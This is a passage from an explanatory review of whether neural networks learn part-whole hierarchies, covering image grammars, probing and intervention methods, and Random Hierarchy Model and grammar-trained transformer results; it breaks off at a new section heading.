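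Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu (2013), in *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars*, used a similar trade-off to learn whole grammars from examples without labelled parse trees. For a grammar *G* and examples *x*ᵢ, their program tries to maximise:

exp(−*α* × size of *G*) × Πᵢ *p*(*x*ᵢ | *G*)

The second factor favours grammars that make the examples probable, and the first penalises large grammars, with the constant *α* setting the strength of the penalty. The program begins with a grammar that lists every example, which fits the data perfectly but is very large. It then repeatedly adds an AND-node with a set of OR-nodes beneath it and rewrites the examples using the new node. An AND-node whose three components have three, two and four alternatives covers 24 combinations, including some that may be missing from the data. The program stops when no addition improves the score.

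Tu and colleagues applied the method to images and to sequences of human actions, and it did as well as earlier methods or better. But the program starts with units that are already identified, so it learns how they combine without having to find them in raw pixels. In one set of 61 videos, for example, the actions and their start and end times were already labelled. The program's objective also includes a term that favours a compact grammar over memorised examples. Ordinary network training has no such term, and researchers have since used random grammars to study whether it leads to a hierarchy anyway.

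### Why deep networks displaced image grammars

Zhu and Mumford write that the most obvious reason for the long break in work on image grammars after the 1970s was the difficulty of getting reliable symbols from raw pixels. A rule that builds a bicycle from two wheels is little use if the program can't tell which curves are wheels. Their solution was to keep many uncertain guesses and use larger structures to choose between them, but this makes parsing slower.

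In *Context and Hierarchy in a Probabilistic Image Model*, Jin and Geman (2006) note that finding the best parse in their composition system is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it quickly for large problems. They used a greedy search instead, which starts with the most promising object and repeatedly adds the compatible object that most improves the parse. Yuille and Mottaghi could compute exact answers efficiently, but they assumed that objects don't overlap.

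People also had to supply much of the vocabulary. For a grammar of clothing, an artist sketched 50 photographs of students, and researchers divided the sketches into parts such as collars and cuffs and built the graph by hand. Zhu founded an institute with full-time staff to label images with their parse graphs. *Image Parsing with Stochastic Grammar* (Yao, Yang and Wu) describes this kind of labelling as too time-consuming for each laboratory to do alone. Zhu and Mumford doubted that statistics alone would ever produce the right visual vocabulary, because the vocabulary depends on what vision is for.

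Convolutional networks avoid most of these problems. They learn their own features, need labels only for whole objects, and process an image in a fixed number of steps. They also don't require an early yes-or-no classification of something as a wheel, since each layer passes on graded values and training adjusts all the layers together. But it is no longer clear whether the network represents parts at all.

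Grammars did well where the vocabulary was small and known in advance. Jin and Geman built a system to read Massachusetts licence plates, with about 500,000 nodes representing plates, strings of characters, single characters and pieces of characters. On 385 photographs from Logan Airport in Boston, it correctly read more than 98% of the plates with almost no false detections. The characters on these plates follow a standard format, unlike cats or chairs.

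Supporters of grammars also argued that grammars need less data. Zhu and Mumford criticise the learning methods of their time for requiring too many examples and generalising poorly to new configurations. They report that grammars typically needed 20 to 50 distinct training examples per category. In one experiment with 33 categories, adding examples generated by the grammar to the training set improved recognition by 15%. This supports the idea that recombining parts produces useful new examples, but the experiment compared two versions of the same system, so it doesn't show that grammars learn from less data than deep networks. The number of training images also doesn't account for the work of labelling their parts.

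The argument about hidden objects has a similar gap. In the bicycle example, a grammar can explain why the seat is missing from view and estimate where it should be, but one example does not show how often the method succeeds.

### What a network would have to contain

Researchers can use AND-OR grammars to turn the vague claim that a network "assembles a car from its parts" into specific predictions about the network's internal signals, however well the grammars perform as detectors.

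| Element of the grammar | What a matching network would contain | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Node for a part | A signal for the wheel wherever a wheel is visible | Part coding |
| AND-node | A car signal that the network computes from the wheel and window signals | Construction |
| Node with several parents | One wheel signal that contributes to both cars and trucks | Reuse |
| Sideways link | A car signal that changes when the same parts move into an invalid arrangement | Arrangement |
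| Parse graph of one image | A record of which wheel belongs to which car | Assignment |

If steel and alloy wheels are alternatives under one OR-node, replacing one with the other should leave the car signal almost unchanged, as long as the wheels still match. Removing the wheels altogether should weaken the signal.

The parse graph is the hardest element to look for. A parsing program can create a new node for each wheel it finds, but a network's wiring is fixed, so it would have to represent the assignments of parts to wholes through a changing pattern of activity.

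Correct answers alone can't show whether these elements are present. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) reviews work by researchers who disagree about whether language models already process symbols. But they agree that it is important to examine a model's internal computations to establish that it has systematic representations.

Even an internal test can mislead if a network has the equivalent of an alpha process. Suppose an experimenter switches off the wheel signal and the car signal stays strong. The network might have no connection between the two signals, or it might have one but also recognise the car directly from its outline. Testing the same network on cars with hidden outlines but visible wheels and windows would help distinguish these possibilities.

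## How to test for a hierarchy inside a network

Each of the five requirements needs its own kind of evidence from inside the network. Correct answers on familiar images can't show whether a network contains a part-whole hierarchy, and *No One Metric is Enough!* (Pavlick, 2022) argues that even success on new combinations proves little. Suppose a network learns from blue squares and red circles and then correctly labels a blue circle. It may have combined "blue" with "circle", or it may have placed the new image somewhere between two familiar ones. Failure on new combinations also proves little, because a network with separate colour and shape signals could still call a blue circle red if its colour signal is poor or if red circles are far more common.

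| Requirement | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Simpler explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part coding | A signal follows wheels across new vehicles and backgrounds | The signal follows dark curves or tarmac equally well | The test itself learned to recognise wheels |
| Construction | Changing the wheel signal changes the car signal as predicted | The car signal stays the same even when wheels are the only clue | Both signals respond to the same image features, but neither depends on the other |
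| Reuse | A wheel signal found in cars also affects the lorry signal | Changing it affects only cars | Cars and lorries have separate wheel signals that usually rise together |
| Arrangement | The car signal falls when intact parts move to the wrong places | The car signal stays the same | The network uses a bag of unordered features, and moving the parts damaged some of them |
| Assignment | The activity distinguishes the wheels of two overlapping cars | It groups wheels only by distance or colour | Neighbouring patches have similar activity whatever they belong to |

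### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. To check whether one layer carries information about wheels, for example, researchers run the network on many images, record the layer's activations at each position, and label each position as wheel or not wheel. They train the probe on some of these recordings, without changing the network, and test it on the rest.

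An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about wheels, but so do the original pixels. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn to recognise wheels by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this risk by giving the same probe a second task with random answers. They studied ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. The real task was to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from its vector. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The probe could learn these tags only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

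| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags about equally well. But the largest one also learned the random tags almost perfectly, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps the probe memorise the word's random tag.

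*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that random labels test only the probe. Its probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other experiments had suggested the method was highly selective. If a network's activity clearly identifies each word, a probe can easily attach random tags to words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly it lets someone describe the labels, which accounts for the effort of learning them as well as the final accuracy.

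A good control tests for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. Wheels usually appear near the bottom of a photograph, so a wheel probe could do well from height alone. Shuffling the labels among patches at the same height would keep the link between height and label but remove any other link between patches and labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same design on language models, where the shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of the main probes did better than controls trained on labels shuffled within each position. To test assignment, a probe might judge whether two patches belong to the same object. Its control should compare pairs equally far apart and equally similar in colour, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike.

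### Changing the network's activity

Even a highly selective probe can't show that the network uses the information. That takes a causal intervention. To test whether a car signal depends on a wheel signal, an experimenter would:

1. Find the wheel signal with a probe, and record the car signal for a set of photographs.
2. Run the photographs again, but subtract the wheel signal in the layer where the probe found it.
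3. Let the later layers run normally, and measure the change in the car signal.
4. Repeat the experiment with an unrelated signal of the same size.

The last step matters because almost any large disturbance can make a network less accurate. If the car signal falls only when the wheel signal is missing, that supports construction. If the car signal doesn't fall when the wheel signal is missing, the network may hold another copy of the wheel information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction of activity does not test necessity. Training a new probe after the removal can show whether information about wheels remains.

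Pavlick describes such tests, which she developed with Charles Lovering. They trained image networks to name 18 made-up categories, each a combination of a shape, a layout and a type of stroke. They tested reuse by training a classifier to read the layout from some categories and trying it on others. They tested whether the components were separable by removing the layout information and checking whether shape and stroke were still readable. The networks passed both tests. They also examined the networks' mistakes. If a network builds its answer from components and misreads the layout, it should choose the category that has the wrong layout but the right shape and stroke. These results were preliminary, and Pavlick concluded only that the signals for the parts might be causally involved in the signal for the whole.

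An interchange intervention replaces a signal with its value from another input instead of deleting it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a small task whose structure is known. Each input has four pieces, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the correct answer is:

(*a* = *b*) = (*c* = *d*)

The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A network could solve the task with a two-level tree, which compares the pieces within each pair and then compares the two results. To test for this tree, the experimenter runs the network on one input in which both pairs match, so the answer is "yes", and on a second input whose left pair doesn't match. The experimenter then copies the activity thought to represent "*a* = *b*" from the second run into the first. If the network uses the tree, its answer should change to "no", since the left pair now counts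 as different while the right pair still matches. Interchange accuracy is the fraction of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

### Changing the parts in the image

In other tests, researchers edit the image. Replacing steel wheels with alloy ones, the alternatives in the AND-OR grammar for cars, should barely change the car signal. A small change could also mean that the network ignores wheels altogether, so researchers need a third version with something round but unrelated, such as a clock face, in place of each wheel. The car signal should fall much more for the clocks than for the alloy wheels. Researchers can do this more exactly with artificial grammars, where they know which pieces are synonyms.

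Scrambling moves the parts around, for example by putting the wheels on the roof, to test whether the car signal depends on their arrangement. The signal could also fall because the parts were damaged, since cutting a photograph into squares often slices through wheels. Moving each part whole avoids most of this damage, and the experimenter can check that the wheel signal is still present in the new position.

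Researchers can compare units more directly with parts that people have labeled. For example, annotators outline the wheels in each photograph, and researchers measure how well the outlines match the area where a unit is active. A common score divides the overlap by the total area that either covers. If a unit is active over 60 pixels, the wheel covers 80, and they share 40, the score is 40 / (60 + 80 − 40) = 0.4. A search through thousands of units will turn up some good matches by luck, so researchers need to check the best ones on new images. A poor match doesn't rule out that a unit codes for a part, since a network's parts, like those of a deformable part model, may have no everyday name.

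Synthetic data removes uncertainty about labels, because the researcher writes the rules that generate each example and so knows its true part-whole tree. The network may still solve the task without using that tree, and a tree found in a network trained on synthetic data might not appear in one trained on photographs.

### Searching for separate subnetworks

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) is the most direct search for components of this kind in ordinary networks. It tested whether a network that learns a rule with two conditions handles each condition separately or learns only the combination. In one task, the network saw four images and had to pick the odd one out. In each of the other three images, one shape was inside another and touching it. The odd image could break the rule because the shapes weren't touching, because neither was inside the other, or for both reasons.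 Two other visual rules involved the number of shapes. The language tasks used rules such as requiring both the subject and the verb of a sentence to be singular.

After training a network on the full rule, Lepori and colleagues froze its weights *w* and looked for a subnetwork that could handle "inside" alone. They trained a mask *m*, which has a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to switch off, to minimise:

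error on the "inside" task using *w* × *m* + *λ* × (number of weights kept)

The penalty *λ* favours small subnetworks. Gradual training can't flip a mask entry directly between 0 and 1, so each entry started at a value in between, and training pushed it steadily towards 0 or 1.

They then tested each subnetwork on two sets of images, one where the odd image broke only the "inside" condition and one where it broke only the "contact" condition. If the network handles the conditions separately, the "inside" subnetwork should do better on the first set, and removing it from the full network should reduce performance more on the first set than on the second. If the network learned only the combination, removing the subnetwork should reduce performance equally on both sets.

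The subnetworks behaved as predicted in all 16 combinations of network type, rule and condition. But Lepori and colleagues also found subnetworks in networks with random weights that could handle one condition and not the other, so a mask can evidently create a working component that the full network never used. The removal test is therefore the stronger evidence, and it gave a statistically significant effect in only 8 of the 16 combinations. For ResNet50, a convolutional network, results for three of the six visual conditions did not differ significantly from those for random networks. In networks that learned to combine number and contact, "contact" seemed to occupy a small separate subnetwork, while "number" was more spread out.

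The comparison with random networks also slightly favours the trained ones, because Lepori and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the clearest separation in each trained network, then reused them for the random networks. They conclude that many networks split up their tasks to some extent, though most do so imperfectly. Training a language model on general text first made the separation more consistent, but the equivalent step for images gave no clear benefit. The study left out vision transformers because they never learned the tasks well enough.

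These results bear mainly on construction, since they show that a network's answer can depend on separable components. But "inside" and "contact" are relations between shapes, not parts like wheels, and the experiment didn't test whether the same component serves several rules. Lepori and colleagues cite an earlier study by Csordás and colleagues that looked for such reuse and found that subnetworks trained on one portion of a dataset often failed on another.

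### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can also produce the same output through very different internal organisation. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 pictures, chose the most interesting ones, and received altered versions of the networks that had drawn them. Nobody set out to make a skull, and the network's ancestors drew left-right symmetry first, then a face-like pattern, and only later the skull.

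Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it at every pixel draws the whole picture. The activity of any neuron across all the pixels is also a picture, so researchers can see what each neuron contributes. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the Picbreeder network into ordinary layers without changing its calculations. They then gave a copy of this layered network random weights and trained it in the usual way, by gradient descent, to reproduce the skull, and the result looks identical to the original.

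Inside the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches, with no symmetry until the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the skull without a recognisable pattern.

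Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores what should be one piece of information, such as the shared form of the two sides, in several disconnected places, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. Under the five requirements, fracture is a failure of reuse, and entanglement makes it hard to isolate any part.

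Single neurons may be the wrong place to look, since a clear signal for the mouth could be spread across many of them. Kumar and colleagues combined neurons in other ways and changed the weights in random directions, and the contrast remained. A more serious limit is that each network draws only one picture. A network that draws a single skull gains little from learning a general way to draw eyes, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a more unified organisation.

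The argument extends to large models mainly by analogy and through examples of uneven behaviour. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, which could mean the model had developed one general method of adding or had just learned more separate ones. By Pavlick's argument, neither the error nor its disappearance reveals the model's internal structure.

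Later experiments suggest that gradient descent doesn't always lead to fracture. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its other weights and retrained it. Some symmetrical, organised features returned. They also repeatedly removed near-duplicate neurons from a dense trained network, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features clearer. Three standard pruning methods did not make the features clearer at the same size. The results depended strongly on the number of layers, and the best number varied from picture to picture.

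Do and colleagues scored each network by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull. This is an imperfect measure of part structure, since a weight with no effect on the picture would also pass. Picbreeder's method doesn't guarantee separate parts. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with a vision-language model that chose the images. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one Kumar and colleagues had trained, but it had no separate controls for the mouth or eyes.

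### Many structures can fit the same network

The skull networks show that one function can have several internal implementations. A harder problem arises when several explanations fit the same network. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence is enough to determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

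In one study, researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could test every possible subnetwork, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, with neurons read as logical operations such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When the researchers started from two possible algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network's activity with perfect interchange accuracy.

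Larger networks generally had more explanations. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid subnetworks in its last few layers alone.

In interchange interventions, researchers usually look for the activity that represents "*a* = *b*" by training a map that re-expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates, then swapping some of those coordinates. Sutter and colleagues proved more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. Like a powerful probe, the map can perform the computation itself. In their experiments, flexible maps reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on the matching-pairs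 task even when the network had random weights. They also matched an algorithm for a language task to small language models that had failed to learn the task.

The image is also ambiguous. People can divide a car into panels and wheels or into a front, middle and back, just as they can divide the stack of chairs in more than one way. Human part labels record only one of these divisions, so a network whose parts don't match the labels may have a different part-whole hierarchy or none.

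### Testing predictions instead of resemblance

The best way to judge a proposed hierarchy is by what it predicts under intervention, rather than by how closely it resembles a labelled tree. The hypothesis that a network builds "car" from "wheel" predicts what will happen if someone removes the wheel signal, swaps it for another, or transfers it to a picture of a lorry. These predictions can turn out false regardless of what people call the parts. They can also reveal differences between networks that ordinary tests miss. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can agree on all the observed data and still respond differently to interventions.

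Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar view, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. But interventions don't completely remove the ambiguity, since all 159 matches in the XOR network passed the interchange test. When several hierarchies lead to the same successful predictions, the evidence supports only what they have in common. For example, they might all imply that the car signal depends on the wheel signal but differ on whether wheels and axles form an intermediate part.

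The predictions also have to be hard to satisfy by accident. Sutter and colleagues' proof doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn a suitable map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. In a convincing test, researchers therefore use a simple map, fix it before the final experiment, try it on unfamiliar images, and show that the same procedure fails on a network with random weights. But restricting the map to simple forms assumes the network stores information simply, so a test could fail because the part signal exists in a more complicated form.

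| Requirement | Method | Strongest conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Part coding | Probe with a control task | The activity contains readily accessible information about the part |
| Part coding | Comparison with human part labels | A signal matches one human way of dividing the object |
| Construction | Removing or swapping the part signal | The signal for the whole depends on the part signal in the tested cases |
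| Construction | Finding and removing a subnetwork | The answer depends on a component that is at least partly separable |
| Construction | Exchanging equivalent parts | The signal for the whole treats the alternatives alike, without ignoring the part |
| Reuse | Finding a part signal in one whole and changing it in another | Both wholes depend on the same signal |
| Arrangement | Scrambling intact parts | The signal for the whole depends on where the parts are |
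| Assignment | Probing pairs of patches, then swapping the signal that links them | The network uses information about which part belongs to which whole |
| All five | Interventions on synthetic data with a known tree | The network follows that tree, or one that makes the same predictions, on that kind of data |

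## When training produces a hierarchy: results from artificial grammars

Artificial grammars have known part-whole trees, so researchers can use them to measure when training produces a hierarchy and how many examples a network needs to learn one (the task's sample complexity).

### The Random Hierarchy Model

The most studied grammar of this kind is the Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, designed to be simple enough to analyse. Each example starts as one of *n*_c class labels. A rule replaces the label with *s* symbols, further rules replace each of those with *s* more, and so on for *L* rounds. The network sees only the final string of *d* = *s*^*L* symbols and, during training, the label. Each level has its own vocabulary of *v* symbols, and every label or symbol has *m* alternative expansions.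 Part of such a grammar might look like this:

car → wheel · window | window · door

wheel → *p* · *q* | *r* · *p*

The strings *pq* and *rp* are synonyms, so swapping one for the other never changes the class, just as a car with alloy wheels instead of steel ones is still a car. In AND-OR grammar terms, each symbol is an OR-node and each expansion is an AND-node, but there are no sideways links between parts. A program picks the rules at random, except that no two symbols may share an expansion, so the pair *pq* always means a wheel.

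Suppose a grammar has eight classes, eight symbols per level and eight synonyms (alternative expansions) per symbol, and three rounds of rules each replace every symbol with two. Generating a string from a class label then takes seven choices among eight expansions, with one in the first round, two in the second and four in the third. Each class has 8⁷ possible strings, or about 2.1 million, and the whole grammar has about 16.8 million. In general, the total is *n*_c × *m*^((*d*−1)/(*s*−1)), where *n*_c is the number of classes, *m* the number of synonyms per symbol, *d* the string length and *s* the number of symbols in each expansion.

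Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on random samples of these strings and tested them on new ones. Two-layer networks did badly. On grammars with two levels, they needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of strings just to bring their error down to 70% of what guessing would give. Convolutional networks with *L* + 1 layers cut the error to a tenth of the guessing rate with only about this many examples:

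*P** ≈ *n*_c × *m*^*L*

| Levels | Length of string | Possible strings | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 281 trillion | 32,768 |

Each extra level squares the number of possible strings but multiplies the number of training examples the deep network needs by only eight. With three levels, the network classifies strings correctly after seeing about one in 4,000 of the possible strings, so it can't be relying on stored examples. Fully connected networks with more than *L* layers gave similar results, so the advantage doesn't depend on convolution.

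### Finding synonyms by counting

A network that sees only strings and labels can discover synonyms from how often they occur in each class. Because the rules are random, some classes put a wheel in the first position more often than others, so *pq* is also more common there. Its synonym *rp* is distributed across classes in exactly the same way, because both come from a wheel and the class doesn't affect which one is chosen. Pairs with matching distributions are therefore very likely to be synonyms. Replacing every pair with the name of its group shortens the string from eight symbols to four, and doing this twice more gives the label.

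The number of examples needed depends on how accurate the counts have to be. In the grammar with three levels, 8³ = 512 sequences of choices lead from a given class to a given position. These sequences end in 64 possible pairs, so about eight lead to each pair. The frequency of a pair typically varies between classes by about 1/√8, or 35%, and this variation is the signal. With *P* training examples, each combination of a class and a pair occurs about *P*/512 times, and random fluctuations change this count by a fraction of about 1/√(*P*/512). These fluctuations are as small as the signal when *P*/512 = 8, or *P* = 4,096. For any grammar of this type, the same calculation gives *n*_c × *m*^*L*, the number found in the experiments.

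Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network that sees one pair from each string. In a single training step, the change in a hidden unit's response to a pair depends only on how often the pair occurs with each label. With enough examples, the unit therefore ends up responding to all synonyms alike.

This argument covers only the bottom level. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) extends it to the whole model, proving that deep networks can learn it when gradient descent trains them one layer at a time. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a similar result for a different class of hierarchical data and for residual networks, whose layers add to the previous layer's output instead of replacing it. Neither proof covers ordinary training, which changes all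 the layers at once. The experiments support the conjecture that shallow networks cannot learn the model efficiently, but it has not been proved.

### Synonym sensitivity

To find out whether trained networks really group synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activity changed. If *f*ₖ(*x*) is the activity of layer *k* on input *x*, the layer's sensitivity to synonyms at level *l* is:

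*S*ₖ,ₗ = average of ‖*f*ₖ(*x*) − *f*ₖ(*x*′)‖² / average of ‖*f*ₖ(*x*) − *f*ₖ(*y*)‖²

Here *x*′ is the same input with every group at level *l* replaced by a random synonym, and *y* is an unrelated input. A value near 0 means swapping synonyms barely changes the layer's activity, and a value near 1 means it changes the activity as much as switching to an unrelated input does.

In networks trained on the example grammar above, sensitivity to the lowest-level synonyms fell towards zero from the second layer onwards. Sensitivity to the next level's synonyms fell towards zero from the third layer, and sensitivity to the top level's from the fourth. These drops and the drop in test error all occurred at about the same number of training examples. For grammars of different sizes, the sensitivity curves for the lowest level lined up once Cagnetta and colleagues divided the number of examples by *n*_c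 × *m*^*L*.

This is the test of exchanging equivalent parts, without the risk that the network ignores the parts. Inputs in the Random Hierarchy Model contain only parts, so a network that ignored them would do no better than guessing. The results are good evidence for part coding and construction, although swapping symbols in the input is a less direct test than changing the part signals inside the network.

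### When a hierarchy in the data is not enough

Two further experiments show that a network can fail even when its data has a perfect hierarchy. In the first, Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks in the lazy regime, where the weights stay close to their random starting values. These networks learn to combine the features they started with but don't learn new ones, so they can't merge synonyms layer by layer. The number of examples they needed grew exponentially with the length of the string, even when their layers matched the levels of the grammar.

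The second experiment kept the hierarchy but used rules that made every pair equally common in every class, so counting pairs gave no information about the class. Deep networks did little better than chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, especially with larger vocabularies. A simple case of this problem is deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, where no single digit gives any hint of the answer. A network will therefore learn a part in this way only if the part is informative by itself. Wheels probably are, since they are much more common in pictures of vehicles than of animals.

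### Parts that can move

In the original model, every part has a fixed position. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) adds *s*₀ blank symbols per part, so that each part can sit anywhere in a small patch of *s*₀ + 1 positions. Parts can also shift in a deformable part model, but here they move within the patch without penalty. With the blanks added, a convolutional network needs about (*s*₀ + 1)² times as many examples as in the original model, regardless of the number of levels. For a network that has to learn separate weights at each position, the factor is (*s*₀ + 1)^*L*, where *L* is the number of levels. With two blanks per part and three levels, the factor is 9 for the convolutional network and 27 for the other.

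Networks needed the same number of training examples to become insensitive to small shifts as to become insensitive to synonyms. This may explain why earlier work on real photographs found that image classifiers with lower error also tend to be less sensitive to slight distortions. In Tomasini and Wyart's model, the lower error and the lower sensitivity both result from learning the hierarchy. But a network that tolerates small shifts in photographs hasn't necessarily learned a hierarchy, since pooling also produces this tolerance.

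### Predicting something other than a label

Most language models learn by predicting tokens instead of class labels. This can also reveal synonyms, because *pq* and *rp* occur with the same neighbours. But a high-level part is connected to any single token only through a chain of rules, and each rule in that chain that the network has not yet learned multiplies the number of examples needed by *m*. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, estimate the total at about *v* × *m*^(*L*+1).

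The number of examples needed is provably almost independent of depth if the learner changes what it predicts. Once it has grouped the lowest-level synonyms, it can predict its own group names instead of the original tokens. Each new level is then as easy to learn as the first, and about *v* × *m*³ examples are enough to recover everything below the class label. For a grammar with five levels, eight symbols per level, eight synonyms per symbol and three parts per expansion, that is about 4,100 examples instead of 2.1 million.

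The proof is for a clustering algorithm, but Korchinski and colleagues also built a network that learns this way through gradient descent. The number of examples it needed grew roughly as *m*^2.9. They found the same pattern in data2vec, an existing method that trains a network to predict its own representation of hidden parts of the input. Two networks trained on the same data could therefore differ in whether they learn the upper levels because their training targets differ.

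### When the tree varies

All the strings in these grammars have the same tree, so the network never has to infer which symbols belong together. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, let each symbol expand into either two or three others. The string *abc* might then be a single three-part expansion, or *ab* might be a complete pair and *c* the start of the next group. English has similar local ambiguities. In a sentence that begins "the complex houses", "houses" could be a noun or a verb until the reader sees the rest.

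Ambiguity depends on *f*, the fraction of all possible pairs and triples that the grammar allows. When *f* is small, the whole string resolves any local ambiguity. When *f* is large, the same string can have several valid trees with different labels.

Parley and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns the rules from strings and labels alone, without seeing any trees:

1. Measure how strongly each pair of neighbouring symbols correlates with each label. Real pairs stand out from symbols that are neighbours by accident.
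2. Group the real pairs that have the same profile of correlations. Each group represents one parent symbol.
3. Measure the correlations for triples, subtract the part that comes from the pairs inside them, and match each real triple to a parent.
4. Mark every stretch of the string that each parent could have produced, including false matches, and repeat the process with the parents as the new symbols.

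They prove that this works for large vocabularies, where false matches correlate too weakly with the label to cause errors. They also conjecture that deep networks need about as many examples as the algorithm:

*P** ≈ (*p*₂²/2)^(1−*L*) × *v* × *m*₃ × *m*₂^(*L*−1)

Here *p*₂ is the probability that a symbol expands into two parts, and *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the numbers of two-part and three-part expansions per symbol. For grammars with three levels that allow a quarter of all combinations, the formula predicts that doubling the vocabulary multiplies the number of examples needed by 32. Results for convolutional networks closely matched this prediction. Results for transformers also matched the formula, though Parley and colleagues tested them only on grammars with little ambiguity. On grammars with three levels, a network with separate built-in filters for pairs and triples needed far fewer examples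 than a transformer, but the number it needed grew at the same rate.

These experiments measure how much data the networks need, which is only indirect evidence that the networks parse the way the algorithm does. The grammars also give every branch of the tree the same depth, so a phrase can never contain another phrase of its own type, whereas English clauses often contain other clauses.

### Inside transformers trained on grammars

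In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) looked inside transformers about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They trained these networks to predict the next token in strings from highly ambiguous grammars with seven levels. The strings were often hundreds of tokens long, and the training data did not include their parse trees. The best networks completed unfamiliar strings with almost no grammatical errors.

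Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to name the phrase that each token belongs to at every level of the tree. These are the percentages of correct answers on their hardest grammar:

| Network | Smallest phrases | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Largest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Trained transformer with fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
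| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained transformer | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The trained transformer does much better at every level than the untrained network, which serves as a control for what the probe can learn on its own. DeBERTa, which learns to fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides, does worse on the largest phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it can usually predict a missing token from the 20 or so tokens around it, without inferring the larger structure.

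In the transformers that predict the next token, information about a phrase is concentrated at its last token. Suppose tokens 1 to 3 form one phrase and tokens 4 to 6 form another. To combine them, the network has to bring information from token 3 to token 6. Allen-Zhu and Li found that attention does tend to link the ends of neighbouring phrases, even after they subtracted the average effect of distance. They take this as strong evidence that the network works like dynamic programming. This is the standard method for parsing such grammars, and it solves short stretches first and then combines the results.

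The network with fixed attention weakens this argument. Each of its attention heads averages over a fixed number of preceding tokens, so the network can't attend selectively to the ends of phrases, yet the probes recovered phrases from it just as accurately. It also completed strings from the harder grammars better than the original GPT-2 design, though not as well as the best networks. Linking the ends of phrases may therefore help with prediction, but a network can represent phrases without it.

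The learned structure was also fragile. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced about 15% of the tokens in the opening of a string at random, networks trained on perfect strings completed it grammatically only about 30% of the time. Including errors in the training data raised that rate to between 60% and 82%, depending on the type of error.

### How the layers divide the work

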